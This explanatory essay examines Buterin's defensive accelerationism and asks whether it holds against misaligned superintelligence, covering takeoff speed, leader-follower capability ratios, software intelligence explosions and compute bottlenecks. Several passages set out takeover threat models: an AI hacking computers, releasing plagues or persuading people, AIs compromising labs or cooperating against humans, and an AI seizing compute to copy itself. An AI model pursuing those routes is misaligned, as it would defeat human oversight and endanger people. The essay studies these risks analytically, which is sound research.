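# Defensive accelerationism and superintelligence: what it assumes about takeoff speed and rival powers

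## What does defensive accelerationism say about superintelligence, and what does it assume?

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is the strategy of speeding up technologies that favor defense and spread power, instead of speeding up or slowing down all technology. The name plays on "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that wanted faster progress in nearly all technology. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed d/acc in *My techno-optimism* on November 27, 2023. He was responding to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had published a manifesto a month earlier championing technology and markets and rejecting what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. Buterin agreed that technology has made life far better and that delaying it does harm. But he thought that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that the pursuit of profit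 would not select them.

Much of the essay concerns familiar dangers such as pandemics and hacking. The hardest case for the strategy is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Such an AI might be misaligned, that is, it might pursue goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Whether d/acc helps against that depends heavily on how fast AI improves and who else has strong AI at the time.

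### Defense and decentralization

The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea from the effective altruism movement that calls for promoting technologies that protect and discouraging those that help attackers. In *d/acc*, an essay written a year later, Buterin (2025) defined defensive accelerationism as building technologies that shift the offense-defense balance toward defense, and doing so without handing more power to central authorities. The offense-defense balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend.

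Buterin argues for combining defense, decentralization and acceleration by describing what goes wrong without each. Spreading technology widely without regard to whether it favors defense leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone who poses as a protector and never gives up power. Centrally controlled defense fails when the central authority is itself the danger. His example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from risky virus research that governments funded. A society that tries to defend itself by halting progress will lose ground to anyone who breaks the halt.

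The political core of defensive accelerationism is the claim that easy defense supports free government. Buterin's favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and which he regards as close to a classical liberal ideal. He adds Zomia, the Asian highlands where stateless peoples long kept out of reach of lowland rulers, and contrasts both with the open Eurasian steppe. He argues that people fight until the strongest party rules where defense is hard, but can leave each other alone where it is easy. By the same reasoning, the faster a country can make vaccines, the less it needs to police people who spread disease.

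He sorts defensive technology into four fields:

- Physical defense includes missile shields, but Buterin puts more weight on resilient infrastructure, such as satellite internet and ways of living that do not depend on long supply chains.
- Biological defense covers clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that people can make locally. He wanted the world to be able to go from a new pathogen to available vaccines within a month.
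- Cyber defense deals with attacks where reasonable people agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Secure hardware, hardened operating systems and cryptography belong here.
- Information defense deals with cases where they may not agree, such as misinformation. He likes Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that surfaces corrections when users from across the political spectrum approve of them.

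Technologies do not always divide cleanly into defensive and offensive. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that many nuclear-armed states describe their arsenals as defensive, and that a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin had already granted that the boundary is blurry, and compared "defense" with "freedom", which is also hard to define but still worth having. That answer seems fair for air filters but less satisfactory for AI, since a program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, whether attacker or defender.

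### Three paths for superintelligence

Buterin conceded that the four fields did not yet deal with superintelligent AI. He thinks AI is a new type of mind that could displace humans as the most powerful species, rather than another invention like the printing press. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reasons to take what humans need and to remove humans as a threat. The essay then considers three ways forward.

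One approach is a single worldwide project, such as a multinational consortium with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. A variant is the "pivotal act", in which a superintelligence does one thing that makes the world easier to defend, and humans then remain in charge. Buterin objects that nobody trusts any particular institution with that much power. He had run nine polls, one for each of three possible monopolists on each of three platforms, asking whether people would prefer a monopoly with a ten-year head start or a ten-year delay for everyone. Respondents preferred the delay in all nine, by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen noted that people who follow Buterin online tend to be looking for alternatives to state-run money, so the polls are weak evidence of what anyone else would prefer.

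Opponents of a single project often favor what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many companies and countries develop many AIs, so that none grows far more powerful than the others and a balance of power survives. Buterin, who invented d/acc, was doubtful. Ethereum had spent years trying to stop any one program from dominating its network, and it took deliberate, coordinated effort to bring the leading program's share down from above 70% to under 45%. Many ordinary markets drift toward monopoly too. He expected the balance to be even shakier with superintelligence, because an AI that improves itself might pull ahead very quickly, and once AIs are stronger than humans, nothing outside them could restore the balance. Nielsen was also "very skeptical" of arguments that rely on multiple poles. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Buterin still saw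 the appeal of a balance of power and still thought it could easily be unstable.

Buterin would be unhappy even with a stable balance, since humans might live in it as the pets of their machines. He preferred that humans merge with AI. This would begin with tools that keep a person involved at every step, go on to brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps end with human minds running on computers. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, doubted that this would arrive before dangerous AI did, or that the human part would add anything. He compared the hybrid to an aircraft built around a bird. Buterin answered that intelligence is harder to specify than flight and that AI learns from human writing, so the human part may contribute something useful. He admitted that competition could still eliminate it.

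In 2023, defensive technology and the future of superintelligence were nearly separate subjects. Buterin connected them in January 2025 by asking how an AI would take over the world. It might hack our computers, release a plague, or persuade us to trust it or to distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defense each block one of those routes. This version of d/acc amounts to an answer to misaligned superintelligence, but it assumes much more about the world than the original list of useful inventions did.

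### Takeoff and the balance of power

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, whereas a timeline is how long it takes to reach human-level AI. Ajeya Cotra explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that the usual definition of takeoff speed, the time this passage takes, comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called a takeoff "slow" if it lasted decades or centuries, but usage has since shifted. On the "slow" view that Cotra describes, the world changes beyond recognition within years of AI automating science. On the "fast" view, AI far beyond human ability appears within months of AI taking over AI research.

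That fast view usually involves a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace with little or no growth in computing hardware. Cotra adds that physical technology may hardly improve during such an explosion, which matters for plans to install air filters.

A takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, describes continuity as a measure of surprise. In a continuous takeoff, capabilities follow trends that an observer could have extrapolated; in an abrupt one, they jump. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared a fast, continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of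 them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Smooth progress of this kind would give defenders some warning, but not necessarily enough time to do much about it.

The remaining terms describe who holds power during the takeoff. A multipolar world has several actors of comparable AI power, and a unipolar world has one that outmatches the rest. A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, usually measured in months. A lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others combined is a decisive strategic advantage. The effect of a given lead depends on takeoff speed. Cotra notes that a six-month lead in AI might translate into a centuries-long lead in weapons if takeoff is fast enough.

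### The two assumptions

As an answer to misaligned superintelligence, d/acc assumes the following:

1. Defenders have enough time to build protective technology and to deploy it before a misaligned AI is able to overwhelm them.
2. At least one capable actor that the misaligned AI does not control stays near the frontier of AI capability.

Years before takeoff count toward the first assumption, since a ventilation system installed early still works later. But some defenses may be impossible to design without very advanced AI, and work on those can't start until such AI exists. The second assumption can hold even if developers are unequal, but having several companies is not enough to satisfy it. Five leading labs offer no protection if a misaligned AI has compromised all five labs' systems, or if their AIs cooperate against us.

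Either assumption can fail while the other holds. If one government held a monopoly on advanced AI through a twenty-year takeoff, there would be plenty of time, but nobody else would have a comparable AI to defend with. If three companies stayed level through a three-month takeoff, there would be rivals, but hardly any time for defensive work such as refitting hospitals.

Buterin is fairly open about needing both, most clearly in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, July 2025). *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which misaligned AI kills humanity by 2030. Buterin argued that the scenario lets the leading AI grow enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stand still. He wrote that his arguments become more compelling the longer the timelines are, and agreed that many of his countermeasures would look unrealistic to deploy on a short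 timeline in today's world. But he answered that *AI 2027* does not assume today's world, because it gives humanity extraordinary new technology within a few years. That answer helps only if the defenders can use the technology too. He still preferred delay, judging superintelligence less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty.

He had made a similar concession that January. The criticism of his 2023 essay he found most compelling came from people in AI safety, who said that his program suited a world with fifty years to prepare and that there might be only about six. He responded by proposing regulations, including a temporary pause on AI hardware, which would make little sense if he thought defenders already had enough time.

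The July essay is more direct about rivals. In it, Buterin responds to opponents of open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters are published, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them). Many of these opponents believe that defense is hopeless and that the only safe course is for a well-intentioned developer to reach superintelligence first. Buterin replies that defense becomes unrealistic precisely when one actor is far ahead and no rival is "at least somewhat keeping up". The essay doesn't quantify "somewhat", but his conditions for a successful defense also suggest that rivals must keep up: physical security must be run by local authorities that are not all controlled by the hostile AI, the AI must be unable to hack every other defender at once, and it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist.

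Buterin admits this, but he uses it as an argument for policy. He calls the gap between the leading AI and everyone else a knob that people can turn, so he favors diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developers to everyone else. He stops short of saying that speeding up frontier AI is good as long as the work is open source. How much people can control the gap is uncertain. His experience with Ethereum suggests that keeping rivals level takes constant effort even without self-improving technology.

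### Protection against human misuse

Much of d/acc does not need these assumptions at full strength. For example, Buterin's January 2025 essay imagines people ending a pandemic in 2042 without needing a superintelligence. Scientists sequence the virus, and by the next day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Filtered air has already slowed its spread. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak within two months.

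A terrorist who released an engineered virus would run into the same filters and testers. The assumption about rivals holds almost trivially in this case, because a human attacker does not control the world's laboratories and governments. Time still matters, however. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) describes the view that, even if no AI takes over, AI will very soon bring cyber, physical and biological threats that society needs much longer to adapt to. Nielsen raised a different worry about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilization and would be trivial to make if we knew how. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he thinks it is a good start that does not address the main problem of how to avoid discovering them.

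A misaligned superintelligence is a harder opponent than the terrorist, even if it uses the same weapon. It could look for weaknesses the defenders had overlooked, strike in several places at once, and perhaps run inside the systems they depend on. The pocket tester defeats the virus of 2042 because somebody can update it in a day. If an AI designed a new pathogen every day, the tester would be useful only if someone with comparable AI could keep up.

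## How does the speed of AI progress decide whether rivals stay close?

In his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin gave a mathematical reason for doubting that many AIs would stay close enough in power to balance one another. If every AI grows exponentially, doubling its capability in the same fixed time, the ratios of power between them stay constant. If growth is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, an AI that is slightly ahead gets further ahead even in proportion. The worst case is a sudden leap, in which whoever first discovered nanotechnology, or a way to multiply computing power by a hundred, could use it at once to find the remaining improvements before anyone else and take over everything.

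He was right that exponential growth keeps the ratio between developers' capabilities constant, but that is not very reassuring if the ratio is large. If progress is fast enough, a lead of a few months can make one developer many times as capable as the next.

### What a lead in months is worth

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability doubles every D months. The leader is then L/D doublings ahead, so it is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

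A developer with a hypothetical six-month lead has 1.41 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every twelve months, twice as much if it doubles every six months, and 64 times as much if it doubles every month. Growth is exponential in all three cases, and each ratio stays constant over time. But a developer with 1/64 of the leader's capability is hardly a rival, even though it will reach the leader's current level in six months.

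The importance of a lead measured in months depends on how many times the leader's capability doubles in that time. The AI researcher Beren Millidge wrote in January 2026 that a self-improving AI can pull far ahead of its competitors only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over them. If the doubling time equals the lead, the leader is only twice as capable as its competitors, but if it is a tenth of the lead, the leader is about a thousand times as capable.

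By the same formula, keeping the ratio at 2 or below requires a lead no longer than the doubling time. A government that held the gap between developers at six months would have done enough if capability doubled every six months, but far too little if it doubled every month. Buterin's condition that rivals "somewhat" keep up therefore can't be set as a fixed number of months, because the permissible gap shrinks as progress speeds up.

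Whether the gap in time shrinks too depends on who benefits from the faster progress. Acceleration threatens the balance between rivals to the extent that the leader keeps it to itself. Suppose AI starts doing AI research and makes it ten times as fast. If each developer speeds up only when its own AI reaches the necessary level, the follower speeds up six months after the leader. The lead is still six months, but it now contains ten times as many doublings. If the leader instead sells its AI researcher to everyone as soon as it is ready, both developers speed up together. The follower then covers the old six-month gap in about 18 days, and the ratio between them stays the same.

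### When growth itself speeds up

To illustrate faster-than-exponential growth, suppose the leader's capability is 1/(12 − t), where t is time in months. The follower is on the same path one month behind, so its capability is 1/(13 − t). These numbers are again not a forecast.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Time the leader's latest doubling took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 1.08 | 12 months |
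| 6 | 0.167 | 0.143 | 1.17 | 6 months |
| 11 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 month |
| 11.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 3 days |

The lead is one month throughout. The ratio barely changes in the first half of the year, and most of the widening happens in the final month. A follower that waited until the gap looked alarming would have only weeks to respond.

The ratio between the leader and its rival depends on how many doublings the leader completed during its lead. At month 11.9, with a one-month lead, the ratio is 11, or about three and a half doublings. Putting the leader's latest doubling time, a tenth of a month, into the exponential formula would give 2^10, or 1,024, which is too high because the doublings earlier in that month took longer.

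The curve assumes that capability improves at a rate proportional to its own square. Toby Ord (2026) lists this rule among many possible growth laws in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The formula reaches infinity at month 12, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite, but the formula may still describe a period of very fast growth before it stops applying.

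The ratio between a leader's and a follower's capabilities can grow even without a singularity. A follower that stays a fixed time behind grows at the leader's earlier rate, so the ratio rises whenever growth is speeding up. Ord gives the example of a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but would never reach infinity in a finite time. A developer with a one-month lead would be ahead by 10%, then 20%, then 30%.

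Buterin's sudden leap would give the leader a temporary advantage. If a discovery multiplies the leader's capability by a hundred, and the follower makes the same discovery a month later, the ratio between them is a hundred times larger for that month and then returns to what it was. To take over everything, as Buterin feared, the leader would have to use the month to find the next leap or stop the follower from making this one. In the same interview, Wiblin suggested that an AI could also break away by grabbing a great deal of compute and copying itself very quickly. The two developers would then no longer be on the same path, and the formula would understate the gap.

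### Returns to self-improvement

How AI capability grows over time depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Economists often model the rate of improvement as proportional to A^r, where A is capability and r describes how strongly capability affects that rate. When r is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of a leader's capability to a rival's stays constant. When r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and the ratio increases.

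When r is below 1, the follower's capability grows as a fraction of the leader's, even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If r is one half, capability grows with the square of time. A leader with a six-month head start is then four times as capable as the follower at month 12, but only 1.23 times as capable at month 60. Buterin's three cases in the interview leave out this one, which is the most favorable to a lasting balance.

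Ord shows where r comes from in recent models of AI research, which measure A as the efficiency of AI software. Doubling A lets the same hardware do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But researchers get in each other's way, so doubling their number less than doubles progress, and good ideas get harder to find. If λ stands for how much additional researchers help and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find, then r = 1 + λ − β with a fixed stock of computing hardware. Growth is faster than exponential exactly when λ is larger than β.

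Nobody knows these quantities well. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives rough estimates in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Its median assumption is that once AI fully automates AI research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. That corresponds to an r of 1.2, which is enough for ratios to widen, though slowly at first. Forethought thinks the true number of doublings could be as low as two or higher than ten.

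### How training time slows the leader

When an AI thinks of a better training method, someone still has to train the next model before there is a better AI. Forethought estimated that this training took about three months for the most advanced systems in 2025. Ord calls the time from one improved AI to the next the "generation time".

Generation time is different from doubling time. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it, but the second has twice the generation time. Ord proves that growth can't reach a singularity unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough. If every generation takes three months, only four fit into a year, however large the improvement in each. The rule behind the table above would then produce extremely fast growth but no singularity.

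This rules out the most extreme curves, but it doesn't keep rivals level. Suppose each generation takes three months and makes the AI four times as capable, and the follower is two months behind. The leader is four times as capable for two months, then the two are equal for one month until the leader's next model arrives. Long training runs make the gap open and close in jumps. If each generation also multiplies capability by more than the last, the jumps get bigger.

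Training time helps the follower mainly by slowing the whole software explosion, so that any given lead contains fewer doublings. Forethought ran a simple model of software progress after AI has taken over AI research. Under one set of assumptions, software reached the model's singularity in about 5 months if improvements took effect instantly. If the developer had to keep retraining its AI, reaching that point took 16 months starting from a 100-day training run and 10 months starting from a 30-day run.

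In a second calculation in the same note, retraining matters much less. If developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, using some of their efficiency gains to do so, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace rises only from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining therefore slows acceleration much more if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long, than if developers have had years to adapt. Some improvements also need no retraining from scratch, such as better tools, more efficient ways of running a model, and perhaps fine-tuning. Ord expects that these improvements would quickly run out if the underlying model stayed the same.

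Ord thinks it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over and generation times fall, becomes exponential again at a much faster rate when they can fall no further, and finally levels off. If the lead is three months and the doubling time falls from twelve months to one, the formula gives a ratio that starts at 1.19, climbs to 8 and stays there until progress slows. The ratio then falls back toward 1 as the follower reaches the same plateau. The danger in this scenario comes in the middle phases, and it is temporary if the leader does nothing irreversible with its advantage.

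### Ceilings

The return to 1 assumes that both developers reach the same ceiling, which they might not. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from lower limits, such as those set by silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. An intelligence explosion might also stall early because of some flaw in the AI that started it. A follower with worse data or a less promising design could level off below the leader and stay there.

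The limits on software progress may also be far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that after AI automates AI research, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches effective limits, which is roughly 20 to 53 doublings. A leader could stay ahead for a long time before reaching those limits.

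Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same growth argument to economies. It considers a country that has reached 90% of world output through better technology. Once that country reaches the limits of technology, others catch up, unless it has already claimed most of the solar system's energy and raw materials. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest first could make a temporary lead permanent.

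### Copying

In practice, followers copy discoveries, which is usually cheaper than making their own, but the simple model leaves this out. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the later twentieth century partly because they could adopt existing technologies. Forethought found this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country would outgrow the rest. It concluded that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow the others, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Companies within that country would be competing to sell the technology abroad.

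AI may be unusually easy to copy because a model can help build its own successor. Parker Whitfill gave an example on the Effective Altruism Forum. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid for the earlier steps. People who replied thought the leader would anticipate this and keep its best models for internal use, or limit how much outsiders could use them. One noted that OpenAI already hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. Another pointed out that someone might steal the model.

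But theft could get harder. A commenter discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs replaced human researchers, because no humans would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a company staffed by AIs, and the leader would have the better hackers. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, could then outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

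This argument seems strong for a leader that keeps its AI to itself, but weak for one that sells it to millions of customers. In either case, the speed of copying has to be judged against how quickly capability doubles. If followers can reproduce anything within a month, the lead never exceeds a month. A one-month lead is very small if capability doubles every year, but it makes the leader about twenty times as capable if capability doubles every week.

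### Capability and power

All these ratios describe capability, and a developer that is twice as capable does not necessarily have twice the power. The ratio also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord illustrates this with chess ratings, which are the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so linear progress in rating points is exponential progress in the odds of winning. A rating of 3,600 is 1.125 times a rating of 3,200, but the stronger player has roughly ten-to-one odds of winning. Arguments about whether AI progress is exponential often depend on this choice of scale.

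Software efficiency is easier to interpret, since total AI labor is efficiency multiplied by compute. If the leader's software is twice as efficient, a follower needs twice as many chips to run the same number of equally good AI researchers, and 64 times as many if the ratio is 64.

Followers can also join forces. Suppose a leader faces three equal followers who pool everything, and that their capabilities add up. The leader has 32% of the total if it is 1.41 times as capable as each follower, 40% if it is twice as capable, and 96% if it is 64 times as capable. It has more than half once it is more than three times as capable. In Forethought's similar model of trade, a country with 25% of world output can't outgrow a trading bloc with the other 75%, because the bloc is the larger economy and grows faster. These results are encouraging for d/acc when the leader's advantage is small and the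 followers trust each other. But intelligence may not add up the way output does. For example, three average chess players who consult each other will still lose to a grandmaster.

Power also depends on things other than software. RAND, an American think tank, models competition between blocs using three quantities: how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have accumulated. In the model, the blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap between them becomes effectively permanent. AI that speeds up AI research is only one route to such a gap. Forethought notes that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, even if the best AI is inside it. An American AI might spend its first years telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave those robots in Germany.

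## Could AI that improves its own software cause a sudden jump in capability?

A lead of a few months becomes dangerous if AI capability starts doubling every few weeks. The most widely discussed way this could happen is a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves its own software. Whether that would cause a sudden jump depends mainly on how quickly good ideas run out and how far research can go without more chips.

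### The feedback loop

The process works as follows:

1. AI systems do the work of AI researchers. They propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results.
2. This work produces better software, which includes algorithms, training data and training methods.
3. With better software, the same chips can run more AI researchers or train more capable ones.
4. The larger or smarter workforce goes back to step 1.

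*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains why software matters more than hardware in the short run. A company can use an improved AI for further research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The group behind the paper includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

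The automated workforce could number in the millions from the start, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ now. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a day of one researcher's work takes about half a million. The hardware could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, or anywhere from 2 million to 200 million if the half-million figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than current systems, and that none of the hardware is used to serve customers.

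Until automation is complete, people slow the loop down. If humans still do a tenth of a project at their old speed, the project can go at most ten times as fast, however many AIs do the rest. If they do a hundredth of it, the limit is a hundred times. Automation that advances steadily can therefore have modest effects for years and then very large ones near the end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating two effects of better software, cheaper AI labor and a smaller share of tasks that only humans can do. Cheaper AI labor helps little when the human tasks are limiting the project's speed.

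### Diminishing returns

Even a fully automated loop could slow to a stop, because research gets harder as people or AIs use up the easy ideas. Forethought and others measure the returns to research with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all AI research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the workforce. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient and the workforce four times as large. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in half the time, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, the workforce only doubles, each doubling of effort takes as long as the last, and growth is exponential. If r is one half, the workforce grows by 41% while the work doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last and progress slows.

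In the notation of Ord's growth law, this r is λ/β. The law's exponent, 1 + λ − β, is also called r but is a different quantity. The two are equal when β is 1, and one is above 1 exactly when the other is.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked for evidence on r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) by comparing past gains in software efficiency with the growth in research effort behind them. Data on image recognition, for example, suggest that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson concluded that r could well be above 1, although the evidence was thin.

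Davidson and Tom Houlden then asked how large an explosion would be. They gave r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and assumed that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast. They ran a simple model many times, drawing values from these ranges and from one for the ultimate limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Davidson based the limits partly on interviews about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and called them especially speculative. He also accepted that a much wider range would be reasonable, and that it would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

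More recent estimates are slightly higher. Chan and colleagues use work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range extends below 1 in two of the subfields, and in one of them it runs from 0.38 to 2.7. At the average estimate, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, about today's pace, nine doublings take 17 months, and progress is by then more than ten times as fast as today.

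That calculation depends on more than r. It uses the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles progress. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. But the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate boost from adding millions of AI researchers.

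A more serious problem with the historical data is that companies were buying far more chips throughout the period. Some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on training runs getting bigger. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but only small gains in smaller ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, capability would eventually stagnate with a fixed stock of chips, however good the algorithms became. But the estimates of r mostly ignore improvements made after the initial training, and counting those would raise the estimates.

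### Can researchers replace chips?

AI research needs experiments, which run on chips. If the research workforce grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, the result depends on how well labor can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research output no matter how much labor is added.

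The table below shows total research effort as a multiple of its starting level. The figures come from the standard formula, with compute held fixed and labor and compute assumed to be equally important at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No ceiling |

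The results for a σ of 0.8 and a σ of 1 are hard to tell apart with ten times the labor, but differ by almost a factor of four with a thousand times the labor. Past data are therefore a weak guide to what millions of AI researchers could do. The table also shows that capability can make a large jump before a bottleneck stops progress from accelerating.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method uses the large fall in chip prices relative to salaries over that decade. A company that can easily replace people with chips should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They collected data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

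Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. In the first, researchers work with raw compute, and σ is 2.58. This makes labor and compute good substitutes, so an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. The second assumes that researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the company's largest model. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though chips are cheaper. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments. An explosion would require ideas to get so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause one, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

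Their weakest data are on research compute. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over time, the second result in particular could be badly wrong.

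Davidson replied to the bottleneck objection in a 2025 post on LessWrong. He argued that economists' estimates of σ come from ordinary industries and modest changes in inputs, so they are weak evidence about a huge workforce of very capable AIs. These AIs could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. He expected compute to slow an intelligence explosion mainly in its later stages.

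The argument that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments is the weaker one. As Whitfill and Wu note, an algorithm that makes experiments more efficient also makes the largest models more efficient. If experiments have to grow in scale with those models, the company can still run only as many as before. The argument about better choices is stronger, and there is now some evidence for it.

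*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI designs experiments, using eight open-ended AI research problems. The AI decides what to try and draws conclusions, but the same coding agent always runs the experiments, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Replacing the expert with the AI is therefore like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments.

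The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If this continued, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. But Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which double about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right, because when extra compute raises scores only slowly, a small gain in score equals the effect of a large increase in compute. *TasteVal* supports Davidson's claim that better judgment saves compute, but a 40-hour experiment on a single chip is tiny by frontier companies' standards, so it can't show whether researchers can do without experiments at the scale of the largest models.

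### A jump from a new kind of algorithm

The models so far extend the methods AI companies already use. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work more like the brain, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that superintelligence will probably come from a different method. He thinks there is an undiscovered, fairly simple learning algorithm of the kind the human cortex uses. Human brains learned to do science and build technology without a large collection of examples to imitate, which he takes as evidence that large language models are missing something.

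On Byrnes's account, this new approach would look unimpressive for a long time because language models would outperform it. Once it started to work at all, getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take very little research, which he guessed at 0 to 30 person-years. It might also need very little hardware, since the companies' enormous compute budgets reflect the inefficiency of current methods. This would be a sharp jump even if AI did none of the research. The capability trends of language models would give no warning of it, and a small team might reach superintelligence alone.

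The argument is hard to test before the algorithm exists. The brain is evidence that efficient general learning is possible, but not that a crude version would take only a few person-years of work to make superhuman. The brain's learning rules evolved over a very long time, and most new methods in machine learning have needed years of tuning. The success of language models since Byrnes wrote, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, also makes it less clear that they lack an essential ingredient.

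Progress in language models could, however, bring Byrnes's scenario closer, because automated research could lead to the kind of discovery he expects from a few humans. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI that is good only at improving benchmark scores might discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

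### How much AI has sped up research so far

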